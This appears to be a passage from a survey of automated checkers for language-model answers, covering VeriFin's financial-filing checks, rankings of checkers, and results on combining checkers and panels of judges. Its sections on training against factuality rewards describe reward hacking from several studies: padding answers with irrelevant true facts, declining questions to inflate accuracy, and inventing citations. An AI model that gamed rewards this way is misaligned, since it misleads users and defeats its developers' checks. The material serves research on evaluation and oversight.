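Formal checking can extend to some factual claims. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a checker for figures that language models take or calculate from company reports. US companies file these reports in a format called XBRL, which labels each figure with its meaning, period and unit. The filings also specify which figures add up to which subtotals.

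In one example, VeriFin checks an answer for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. A language model identifies the figures, year, unit and formula needed. A program then looks up the filed figures, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, and confirms from the filing that the total is their sum. Finally, the logic solver Z3 tests whether the figures, the formula and the proposed answer are consistent. An answer of $62,151 million passes. If the program can't find a figure or a documented formula, VeriFin gives no verdict.

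Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92 of them wrong. VeriFin accepted none of these wrong answers, while four other methods each accepted between 6 and 92. VeriFin also accepted none of the wrong answers from five other models, and it rejected 1,375 wrong answers across all six.

The test suits VeriFin unusually well because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same filed formulas that the checker uses. On a more varied set of 67 questions, VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it gave no verdict on 13 questions. For this set, its list of formulas included 19 definitions specific to the questions.

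VeriFin also rejected 46 of Claude Haiku 4.5's right answers to the 600 questions. In one case, it compared a correct figure for 2025 with the filing for 2026. Z3's reasoning was correct, but the language model had given it the wrong problem. False alarms matter more as the generator improves. GPT-5.5 got only 3 of the 600 questions wrong, and VeriFin rejected all 3 but also 37 right answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms.

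*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a later system, based partly on VeriFin, on several kinds of question. It shows how the results change when the filed record is no longer enough to answer the question. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, leaves out right answers on which the checker gave no verdict.

| Type of question | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
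|---|---|---|
| Subtotals from filed figures | 1 of 96 | 17 of 501 |
| Questions that often depend on definitions | 4 of 22 | 6 of 35 |
| Analysis in several steps | 21 of 190 | 65 of 134 |

The last row may be too favourable, because Guan and colleagues designed the checks after studying the same 190 wrong answers. They had a language model sort those errors by cause. Only 2 were mistakes in arithmetic, signs or accounting rules, while 145 came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 32 from a wrong definition, method or interpretation. In one case, the arithmetic was correct, but an agent divided the revenue of a Caterpillar division by the wrong total and got 19.1% instead of 17.5%. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, but the differences between the counts are large.

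A logic solver works well for subtotals because the filing contains one official value for each figure and the formula that connects them. Most claims about the world come with no official values or formula. To check whether the new reading room caused the rise in lending at the Marlow Bay library, a solver would need a list of everything else that could have raised lending. No filing contains that list, and if a language model wrote it, the solver would use it without checking it.

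### Ranking checkers by who sets the standard

Safe and VeriFin both apply strict logic to a problem that a language model has set up. In *Grading the Graders*, Yajie Yin (2026) proposes ranking checkers by where their standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The language model itself | Nothing |
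| 1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The output follows the rules |
| 2 | An independent source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| 3 | A precise property that a program can always decide | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| 4 | A proof system for a whole field | Nothing is missing, within that field |
| 5 | A checker for every possible property | Impossible, according to Yin |

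Yin places FacTool between levels 1 and 2 and gives Safe two ratings. Lean's check of the proofs gets level 4, and the theorems get level 0 because a language model writes them. The two ratings describe Safe's weakness well, but they also mean that a single number can't rank such a system.

The framework has had little testing. Yin assessed 11 of the 17 papers in the survey from their abstracts alone. Language models that applied the rules independently agreed fairly well with one another, scoring 0.77 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less with Yin, scoring 0.43 to 0.55. No other person has tried the rules.

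Yin acknowledges that a higher level doesn't mean fewer errors. One security filter at level 0 blocked every attack in Yin's tests. Yin's own mathematics system, which used checks at levels 2 and 3, solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 is the one between correct answers and complete ones. If *C* is the set of proposed answers and *P*(*x*) means that *x* is a right answer, then

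- correctness means that *P*(*x*) holds for every *x* in *C*;
- completeness means that every *x* for which *P*(*x*) holds is in *C*.

Yin's system once gave 2 as the answer to a problem whose right answers were 0 and 2. As in the example from Zou and colleagues, substitution did not reveal the missing 0, but solving the equation with SymPy and comparing the two sets of answers did.

Yin argues that open-world fact-checking can never make this move from level 2 to level 3. No search can prove that an account of the library includes every important fact, such as the budget cut, because there is no equation whose solutions are all the relevant facts.

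Kekatos and colleagues support part of this argument, since they found that fact-checking has no formal specification to test a system against. But they think researchers could partly fill this gap, and they suggest formal methods for several stages of the work. A complete record can also make some factual claims decidable. If a library logs every loan, a program can prove that no book in the log went out more often than a given one. Yin accepts such cases, but the proof covers only the log, and searching the log can't show whether the staff recorded every loan. The argument is convincing on this point, though it follows almost directly from what "open-world" means.

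Yin also claims that no sample of test values, however large, can prove that nothing is missing, but this is too strong when the range of possible values is small. If the library caps late returns at 365 days, 366 tests with the right expected fees cover every possible input to the fee function, and passing them all proves as much as the Lean theorem does for that range.

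## Training a model against a narrow factuality checker

VeriFin and the other checkers described so far judge a finished answer without changing the model that wrote it. Developers can also use a checker's score to change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

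A checker's gaps matter more when it is used to train a model. If it passes some type of error, answers with that error can earn as much reward as correct ones. Answers with the error may become more common if they are easier to write or score slightly higher. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

### Three answers and their rewards

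Suppose a user asks about the history of the Marlow Bay library, and the reward is the share of facts that a search supports. In the table, *S* is the number of supported facts and *T* is the total number of facts.

| Answer | *S* | *T* | *S*/*T* | *S*/(*T* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town has a public library, and it lends books | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A useful history with one wrong date | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
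| The same history with 20 true facts about libraries in general | 29 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

When the reward is the plain share, the two safe facts score higher than the useful history. Adding 1 to the denominator, as in the last column, lowers the score of very short answers and puts the history ahead of the safe facts, but the padded answer then scores highest. A history with ten true facts that reverses cause and effect would also score higher than the one with a wrong date, getting 1.00 by the first formula and 0.91 by the second.

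### Meta's reward for long answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to reason before writing long factual answers. They used the single-fact checker VeriScore for the reward, after speeding it up from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

In early experiments, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail. To discourage such answers, the researchers combined three terms:

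reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *S*) + *μ* × *W*

The second term rewards detail. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much these terms count. For each question, the model generated four answers, and training favoured those with an above-average reward.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

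| Reward | Supported share | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
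| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show reward hacking. Rewarding accuracy and detail together produced the best model by the checker's measures, but GPT-4o preferred that model's answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that the model had added true general statements that had little to do with the question.

They also warn that a reward for accuracy alone leads to short answers. That didn't happen here. The number of supported facts rose from 23.5 to 30.0, possibly because of the 1 in the denominator.

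The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The paper's main model uses the accuracy and relevance terms but not the detail term. It wrote about half as many unsupported facts as the original model and 23% more supported ones. The result was less clear on Factory, a set of especially hard questions, where the share of supported facts rose from 22.2% to 54.8% but the win rate was 47.1%.

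Chen, Kulikov and colleagues evaluated the model with the original version of VeriScore, which uses different language models from the training version. This guards against crediting a model for learning one judge's quirks. But both versions extract the same kind of claim, so they have the same scope, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from the web and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, with this reward and separately with a VeriScore reward.

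| | Original model | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Both rewards reduced unsupported claims by a similar amount, but the VeriScore reward made the model much less helpful. The model tended to write broad statements that were almost trivially true. Another version rewarded the share of claims that no passage contradicted, and the model again wrote correct statements that were less relevant to the question.

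The all-or-nothing reward also has a loophole, because an answer that says very little contradicts nothing. Training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and when the researchers made it too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

### What other researchers found

Results from other groups are mixed. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with the VeriScore reward and with the all-or-nothing reward, as baselines for their own method. They tested the models on five sets of questions, using a score that combines the share of facts that were supported with the number of supported facts. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with all-or-nothing.

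In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including Meta's. They couldn't fully reproduce the results of any of them, and no method improved substantially on the untrained model in a common test. With Meta's method, the share of claims in biographies that were supported rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Meta had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. But they trained for only 11% of the original number of steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so their result doesn't refute Meta's.

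Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. So it rarely accepts an individual claim that is false, and its main weakness as a reward is what it doesn't test. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting facts that a language model judged irrelevant, the share of facts that were supported fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. These drops are upper bounds, because the annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

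### Filtering answers and training on a score

A developer can also use the same checker to filter finished answers, removing whatever it rejects, without training the generator. Luo, Peng and colleagues did this while preparing training data. They had GPT-5 revise 1,000 answers, removing or toning down content from reasoning steps that VeriScore had rated unreliable. The supported share rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the revised answers contained nothing new. A filter like this can remove useful content, but it doesn't teach the generator to write a different kind of answer.

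In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training answers to a question, 600 are sound, 300 contain a false fact that the checker detects, and 100 connect true facts in a misleading way that it can't detect. Filtering out the 300 leaves 700 answers and raises the share that connect true facts misleadingly from 10% to 14%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained their model to maximise the average reward minus *β* times a measure of its distance from the original model. In theory, the best model for this objective gives each answer *y* a probability

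*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup>

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the answer's probability under the original model and *r* its reward. If sound and misleading answers both get a reward of 1, both are multiplied by the same factor, and the misleading share among them stays at 14%.

Now suppose the reward is a graded score, and sound answers average 0.95 because they attempt harder facts, while misleading ones get 1.00. With *β* = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by *e*<sup>0.05/0.02</sup>, or about 12. For every 600 sound answers there are then about 1,218 misleading ones, or 67% of the total. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, so the example shows the direction of the effect, not its likely size. The example may also help explain why the all-or-nothing reward did less damage than the VeriScore reward, since an all-or-nothing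 reward gives no extra credit for padding an answer that already passes.

### Rewards for citations

Some developers reward citations instead of individual facts. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for a research agent in which a language model extracts the claims from a report and judges whether the cited passages support them. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A claim without a citation earns 1 if the judge decides it needs none. A claim can therefore earn full reward even if the cited passage is wrong.

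In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the reward depends on whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. An agent could maximise this reward by citing every document it had found, so the developers added a penalty for irrelevant citations.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) rewarded search agents for both complete chains of cited evidence and the right final answer. These agents did better on several benchmarks than agents rewarded only for the final answer, which tended to take shortcuts and invent claims.

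### When other rewards cover the rest

A second reward can cover what a factuality reward misses, but only if it measures the missing quality and has enough weight. Meta's relevance term repaired most of the damage from the accuracy reward. These results support a common reply to the worry about narrow checkers, which is that the other rewards used in training will cover the gaps.

In Meta's formula, relevance adds at most 0.1. This bonus would raise the useful library history from 0.82 to 0.92, still below the padded one, which would score 0.94 without it. With ten extra facts instead of 20, the padded answer would score 0.90, below the useful one. The bonus therefore discourages moderate padding but not heavy padding. In the shortened run by Amatya and colleagues, the relevance term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3 and had no measurable benefit.

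In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested a much broader reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model judged which criteria an answer met.

They first measured how often that judge was wrong. They took the medical criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy and measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% when the model trained with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. A better judge therefore prevented many of the errors within its scope that a weak judge missed.

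Using a strong judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims.

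The rubrics covered truth but gave it little weight. Criteria for including something accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while those for being correct or leaving something out accounted for 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between this imbalance and the decline as a correlation. They didn't add a search-based factuality checker to the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped. It does show that a reward with many parts can still cover some aspect of an answer poorly, and that training can make that aspect worse.

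### Avoided claims and undetected false ones

A model can raise its factuality score by leaving out claims it is unsure of, or by making false claims that the checker passes. Both may produce the same score, but only the false claims directly misinform the reader.

The all-or-nothing reward mostly taught Qwen3-8B to make fewer claims. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the published rates give the following results per 100 questions.

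| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| After training | 18 | 27 | 55 |

When required to answer every question, the model got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after. Training had preserved its knowledge but made it answer more selectively, so it lost about two right answers in every 100 when it could decline to answer.

A reward can also favor declining questions that the model would probably get right. KnowRL, which Amatya and colleagues also examined, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average. This is more than the 1 point for declining only if *p* is above 2/3, so a model with a 60% chance of being right does better by declining.

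The published KnowRL model declined 93.0% of 500 hard questions, compared with 10.2% before training. The number of right answers fell from nine to two, but Amatya and colleagues measured a rise in accuracy from 2.00% to 5.71%, only because the measure excludes declined questions. The published rise was similar, from 1.92% to 4.56%.

Avoidance is fairly easy to detect by counting right answers and declined questions. False claims that the checker misses are harder to find, because a second checker has to test something the first one didn't. Invented references may be one example, since an evaluator who counts citations without looking them up would reward them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Across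 900 questions, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. A simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking may have caused the increase in invented citations, but that this hasn't been proven. The study had predicted that the increase would be concentrated in questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may also have been following the instruction to give sources. To find out, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of invented citations changed with it.

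The experiments with factuality rewards leave a similar question open, because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and Chen, Asai and colleagues both measured errors in long answers by checking single claims. Such checks miss most connections between facts, so a model could have learned to write more false "because" clauses without changing its measured error rate.

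## Measuring what a checker misses, and combining checkers

A checker's overall score depends partly on which errors the test set contains. Suppose a calculator check catches 95% of arithmetic errors and no reasoning errors. It would catch 85.5% of all errors on a test with 90 arithmetic errors and 10 reasoning errors, but only 9.5% if those counts were reversed. A reader can't tell from either figure that the checker misses every reasoning error.

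### What the test sets contain

In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined nine datasets used to test fact-checkers. Each example pairs a claim with a document, and the checker decides whether the document supports the claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning for about 30,000 examples. The researchers kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the dataset's label and sorted the reasoning into six kinds.

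Most examples needed only direct lookup (finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim). Few needed numerical reasoning. Checking a series of steps was also rare, at most about 0.9% of examples in any dataset. The datasets differed widely in other ways; in one, about half the claims required information from several sentences. The researchers discarded examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. This may have removed many of the hardest ones, so the full datasets may require somewhat more reasoning.

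A checker can do well on such data and still fail at simple conversions. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checker, rejected the claim that water boils at 100 °C because the document gave the temperature as 212 °F. On claims from school arithmetic problems, MiniCheck and a small checker the researchers trained both scored close to chance.

The small checker's typical mistake also varied by subject. On general text, its most common error was accepting claims that merely shared words with the document. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from requiring too much detail, and on mathematical claims, 43.2% came from faulty arithmetic. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting results separately for each subject.

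Faulty labels can also distort a checker's score. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found 117 with the wrong label and 159 that were ambiguous, about 16% in total. The answer to one ambiguous example depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers.

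Four language models picked out the suspect examples, and people reviewed 344 of them. This procedure misses any wrong label that all four models accepted, so 16% is a minimum. It may also favour checkers that resemble the four models. The researchers left those four out of the ranking, but two of them come from OpenAI, which also made o1, the model that rose from third to second.

### Catch rates by error type

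A test of a checker is more informative if researchers know what is wrong with each faulty answer. They can plant errors of known types in correct work, or collect real errors and have experts label them. They can then report how often the checker catches each type.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used both methods to build datasets in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields. Language models made the errors in the medical answers without being asked to. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, and a language model wrote the flawed solutions for mathematics.

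The researchers asked each checker whether a solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. The second question matters because a checker can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a correct step for an error. The table gives the best score by any of eight models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the flaw |
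|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.937 | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% |
| University mathematics | 0.872 | 87.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 76.8% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | Not tested | 40.1% |

The cases in the last row are the hardest because nothing in the conclusion suggests an error. Human experts identified the flaw in only 26.4% of them, and they often disagreed, so some arguments may have no single agreed flaw. A language model decided whether each checker's description matched the expert's, which adds another source of error. Recchia and colleagues warn that planted errors may differ from the ones models would make in practice.

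*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of two checkers catches different types of error. The paper's system writes mathematical models for planning problems, such as which warehouses to open and which customers each should supply. The structure checker translates the model back into a plain description and compares it with the original problem. The solution checker solves the model and checks whether the result makes sense. In one case it found a solution in which two closed warehouses still supplied customers, because the model lacked a rule connecting the two decisions.

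| Type of error | Caught by the structure checker | Caught by the solution checker |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, the quantities to decide | 83% | 95% |
| Constraints, the rules a plan must obey | 67% | 79% |
| Objective, what the plan should minimise or maximise | 89% | 94% |
| Parameters, the numbers in the problem | No entry | 72% |

The structure checker has no entry for parameters because it ignores numerical values by design. It tests whether each warehouse has a capacity limit, but not whether the limit is 3,010 or 300,000. Its average catch rate for the other three error types is 80%. If a test contained equal numbers of all four types and the checker caught no parameter errors, its average catch rate would be 60%.

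Liu and colleagues also tested the checkers on planted errors. They made nine faulty versions of each of 30 correct models by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. Both checkers did well, but a test with planted errors covers only the types its designers thought to include. With only those two kinds of error, this test could not have revealed that the structure checker ignores parameters.

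### The same temperature in another unit

Researchers can also look for false alarms by rewording a correct statement without changing its meaning. Zhang (2026) did this with scientific quantities in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*. The benchmark has 1,500 pairs, each made up of a source sentence and a summary. The summary is either correct or has one of four faults: the wrong kind of unit, a number wrong by a factor of ten or more, a wrong relation such as "higher" for "lower", or an unsupported addition.

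When scored by error type, six existing fact-checkers all got zero for numbers of the wrong size, such as 9.2% in place of 92%. They may still have rejected some of those summaries, because most were designed to judge whether a summary is supported, not to name its type of error. A small language model that Zhang trained for the task had a macro-F1 of 0.899 over the five classes.

That score did not reveal the trained checker's difficulty with unit conversions. When Zhang rewrote quantities in correct summaries in equivalent units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K, the checker accepted only 66 of 181 rewrites (36.5%). It classified 99 of the other 115 as having numbers of the wrong size. It had no trouble with synonyms such as "elevated" for "higher", so the failure was specific to numbers that looked different.

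To fix this, Zhang used unit conversion rules to write equivalent versions of correct summaries and added them to the training data. The checker then accepted 98.2% of the rewritten summaries, and its macro-F1 rose slightly to 0.902. The training data and the test used the same conversion rules, so the result mainly shows that the checker learned those conversions. But the training also raised its accuracy on numbers rewritten in scientific notation from 68% to 96%, which suggests that it learned something more general.

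### Which errors remain

Catch rates by type make it possible to calculate which errors will be left after checking. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of errors that are of type *k*, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the catch rate for that type, then

share of remaining errors that are of type *k* = *p*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>j</sub>)

The sum in the denominator runs over all types. (Here *r* is the whole catch rate, not just the chance that a tool returns the right evidence, as it was in the earlier formula.)

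Suppose a draft contains 60 arithmetic errors and 40 reasoning errors, and a checker catches 95% of the arithmetic errors and none of the reasoning errors. It leaves 60 × 0.05 = 3 arithmetic errors and all 40 reasoning errors. Reasoning errors make up 93% of the 43 that remain, compared with 40% before checking.

By the same calculation, raising the catch rate for reasoning errors from 0 to 10% would remove 4 more errors, while catching every arithmetic error would remove only 3. The live algebra checker is similarly limited because it can improve only answers in which it flags something.

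Both *p* and *r* can change when the generator changes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and checkers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers detected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger generators. A catch rate measured on an old model's errors may therefore be too high for its successor. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) argues that developers should measure a checker on errors from the generator it will check, rather than planted errors or those of other models.

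### When another checker helps

A second checker helps most when it catches errors the first cannot. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, 60 contain an arithmetic error and 40 contain a reasoning error. A calculator check catches 95% of the arithmetic errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers. A reasoning check catches half of the reasoning errors but no arithmetic errors, and wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers. An answer is accepted only if it passes every check, and the checks make their mistakes independently.

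| Checks | Arithmetic errors left | Reasoning errors left | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculator check | 3 | 40 | 18 |
| Two calculator checks | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| One calculator check and one reasoning check | 3 | 20 | 62 |

The second calculator check removes 3 errors and rejects 18 more right answers. The reasoning check removes 20 errors but rejects 44 more right answers. That may be a good trade if a person reviews the rejected answers, but a poor one if the system deletes them.

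Opt-Verifier solved more problems with two different checkers than with either one alone. On 100 industrial planning problems, it solved 45% with both checkers, 41% without the solution checker and 29% without the structure checker. If the two checkers miss errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.33 × 0.21 = 93% of constraint errors. They would still catch 72% of parameter errors, the same as the solution checker alone, because the structure checker doesn't test for them. Using different evidence also helped in the OpenTitan study, where documentation and signal records revealed bugs that the existing tests had missed.

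Checks of the same kind add less than their individual catch rates suggest. An error that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past the next, because whatever hid it the first time may hide it again. In a mathematical model by Han, half of the answers are right and each check misses 30% of errors on average. If the checks are independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five of them are right, but this falls to 95.3% if any two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

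If some errors are invisible to every check, there is a ceiling that no number of checks can exceed. Let *c* be the share of answers that are right and *b* the share of wrong answers that no check can catch. Even without false alarms, the share of passed answers that are right can't exceed

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*)

Suppose half of the answers are right and 40% of the wrong ones contain only reasoning errors, which a calculator can't detect. Then at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%, of the answers that pass a calculator check are right.

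If a checker raises false alarms by rejecting right answers, repeated checks can eventually make the results worse, not just stop improving them. Han describes a checker that accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. If half of the answers are right, 69% of those that pass one check will be right. But if wrong answers that almost always pass are more common than right answers that almost always pass, further checks will eventually remove right answers faster than wrong ones, until nearly everything that passes is wrong.

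### Panels of judges

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by having several language models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth with the formula

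effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *φ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 annotators had chosen. The annotators disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

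Using more accurate models doesn't necessarily prevent checkers from making similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that a checker with different evidence may add little on average but still help in the few cases where one vote decides the result.

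More complicated ways of combining verdicts may not help either. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model trained to combine nine sets of checker scores reached 52.26%, compared with 59.26% for the best single checker, because the weak checkers diluted the strong one. Zhang averaged the trained checker's scores with those of a rule-based program that converts units, and macro-F1 fell from 0.899 to 0.895. The conversion rules had been far more useful as a source of training data.

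### Why low overlap is not wide scope

Other evidence suggests that leading models make fairly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,458 cases labelled by people. In each case, the model judged whether a long research report or a record of a coding agent's work met one stated requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding.

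That is still more than chance would produce. If two judges each got 8% of cases wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the cases that at least one got wrong.

Some of the difference comes from how strict the models are. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strict judges err mostly by rejecting work that meets the requirement, and lenient ones by accepting work that doesn't, so their errors fall on different cases. A system that rejects whatever any judge rejects catches more faults, but it also takes on all the false alarms of the strictest judge.

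Low overlap describes only mistakes within the test's scope, because every judge saw the same output and requirement, and the researchers had removed requirements that nobody could settle from the material supplied. If three judges each checked FacTool's list of calculations for the glasses problem, they might misread different lines, but even if all three read every line correctly, they would still pass the wrong price.

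Asking one judge several times has the same limitation. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from repeated voting came within three to five votes. More votes reduce random variation, but they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

### Checkers that choose their own tools

A language model can choose a check that suits the task instead of running every available one. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes a checker that first lists the problem's conditions and goal, divides the solution into steps, and tests whether the solution is complete and consistent. It then chooses one or more tools from Python, a search engine and a program for formal logic, uses them to solve the problem itself, and compares its result with the proposed answer.

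This gives VerifiAgent a wider scope than a check of single calculations. Solving the glasses problem again could reveal that the total is wrong, but the model could also misread the problem or choose an unsuitable tool. In the formula for the chance of catching an error, choosing the tool adds another step that has to go right.

The table compares VerifiAgent with a plain request to check the solution, using GPT-4o for both.

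| Task | Plain request | VerifiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 93% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics | 75% | 85% |
| Formal logic, two datasets | 75% and 75% | 76% and 77% |
| Factual questions, two datasets | 78% and 56% | 84% and 61% |
| Mixed tasks | 76% | 78% |

The gain was largest in competition mathematics and small in logic, even though VerifiAgent had a logic program available. These are accuracy figures by task, so they don't show which types of error the checker still missed.

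The checker's underlying model also limits how much its tools can help. In another experiment, a model kept generating answers until VerifiAgent accepted one or the attempts ran out. With the reasoning model o1-mini as the checker, GPT-4o's accuracy in competition mathematics rose from 69.4% to 78.0%. When the weaker GPT-4o checked the stronger o3-mini, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%. O3-mini did better by majority voting among its own answers, which reached 91.1%.
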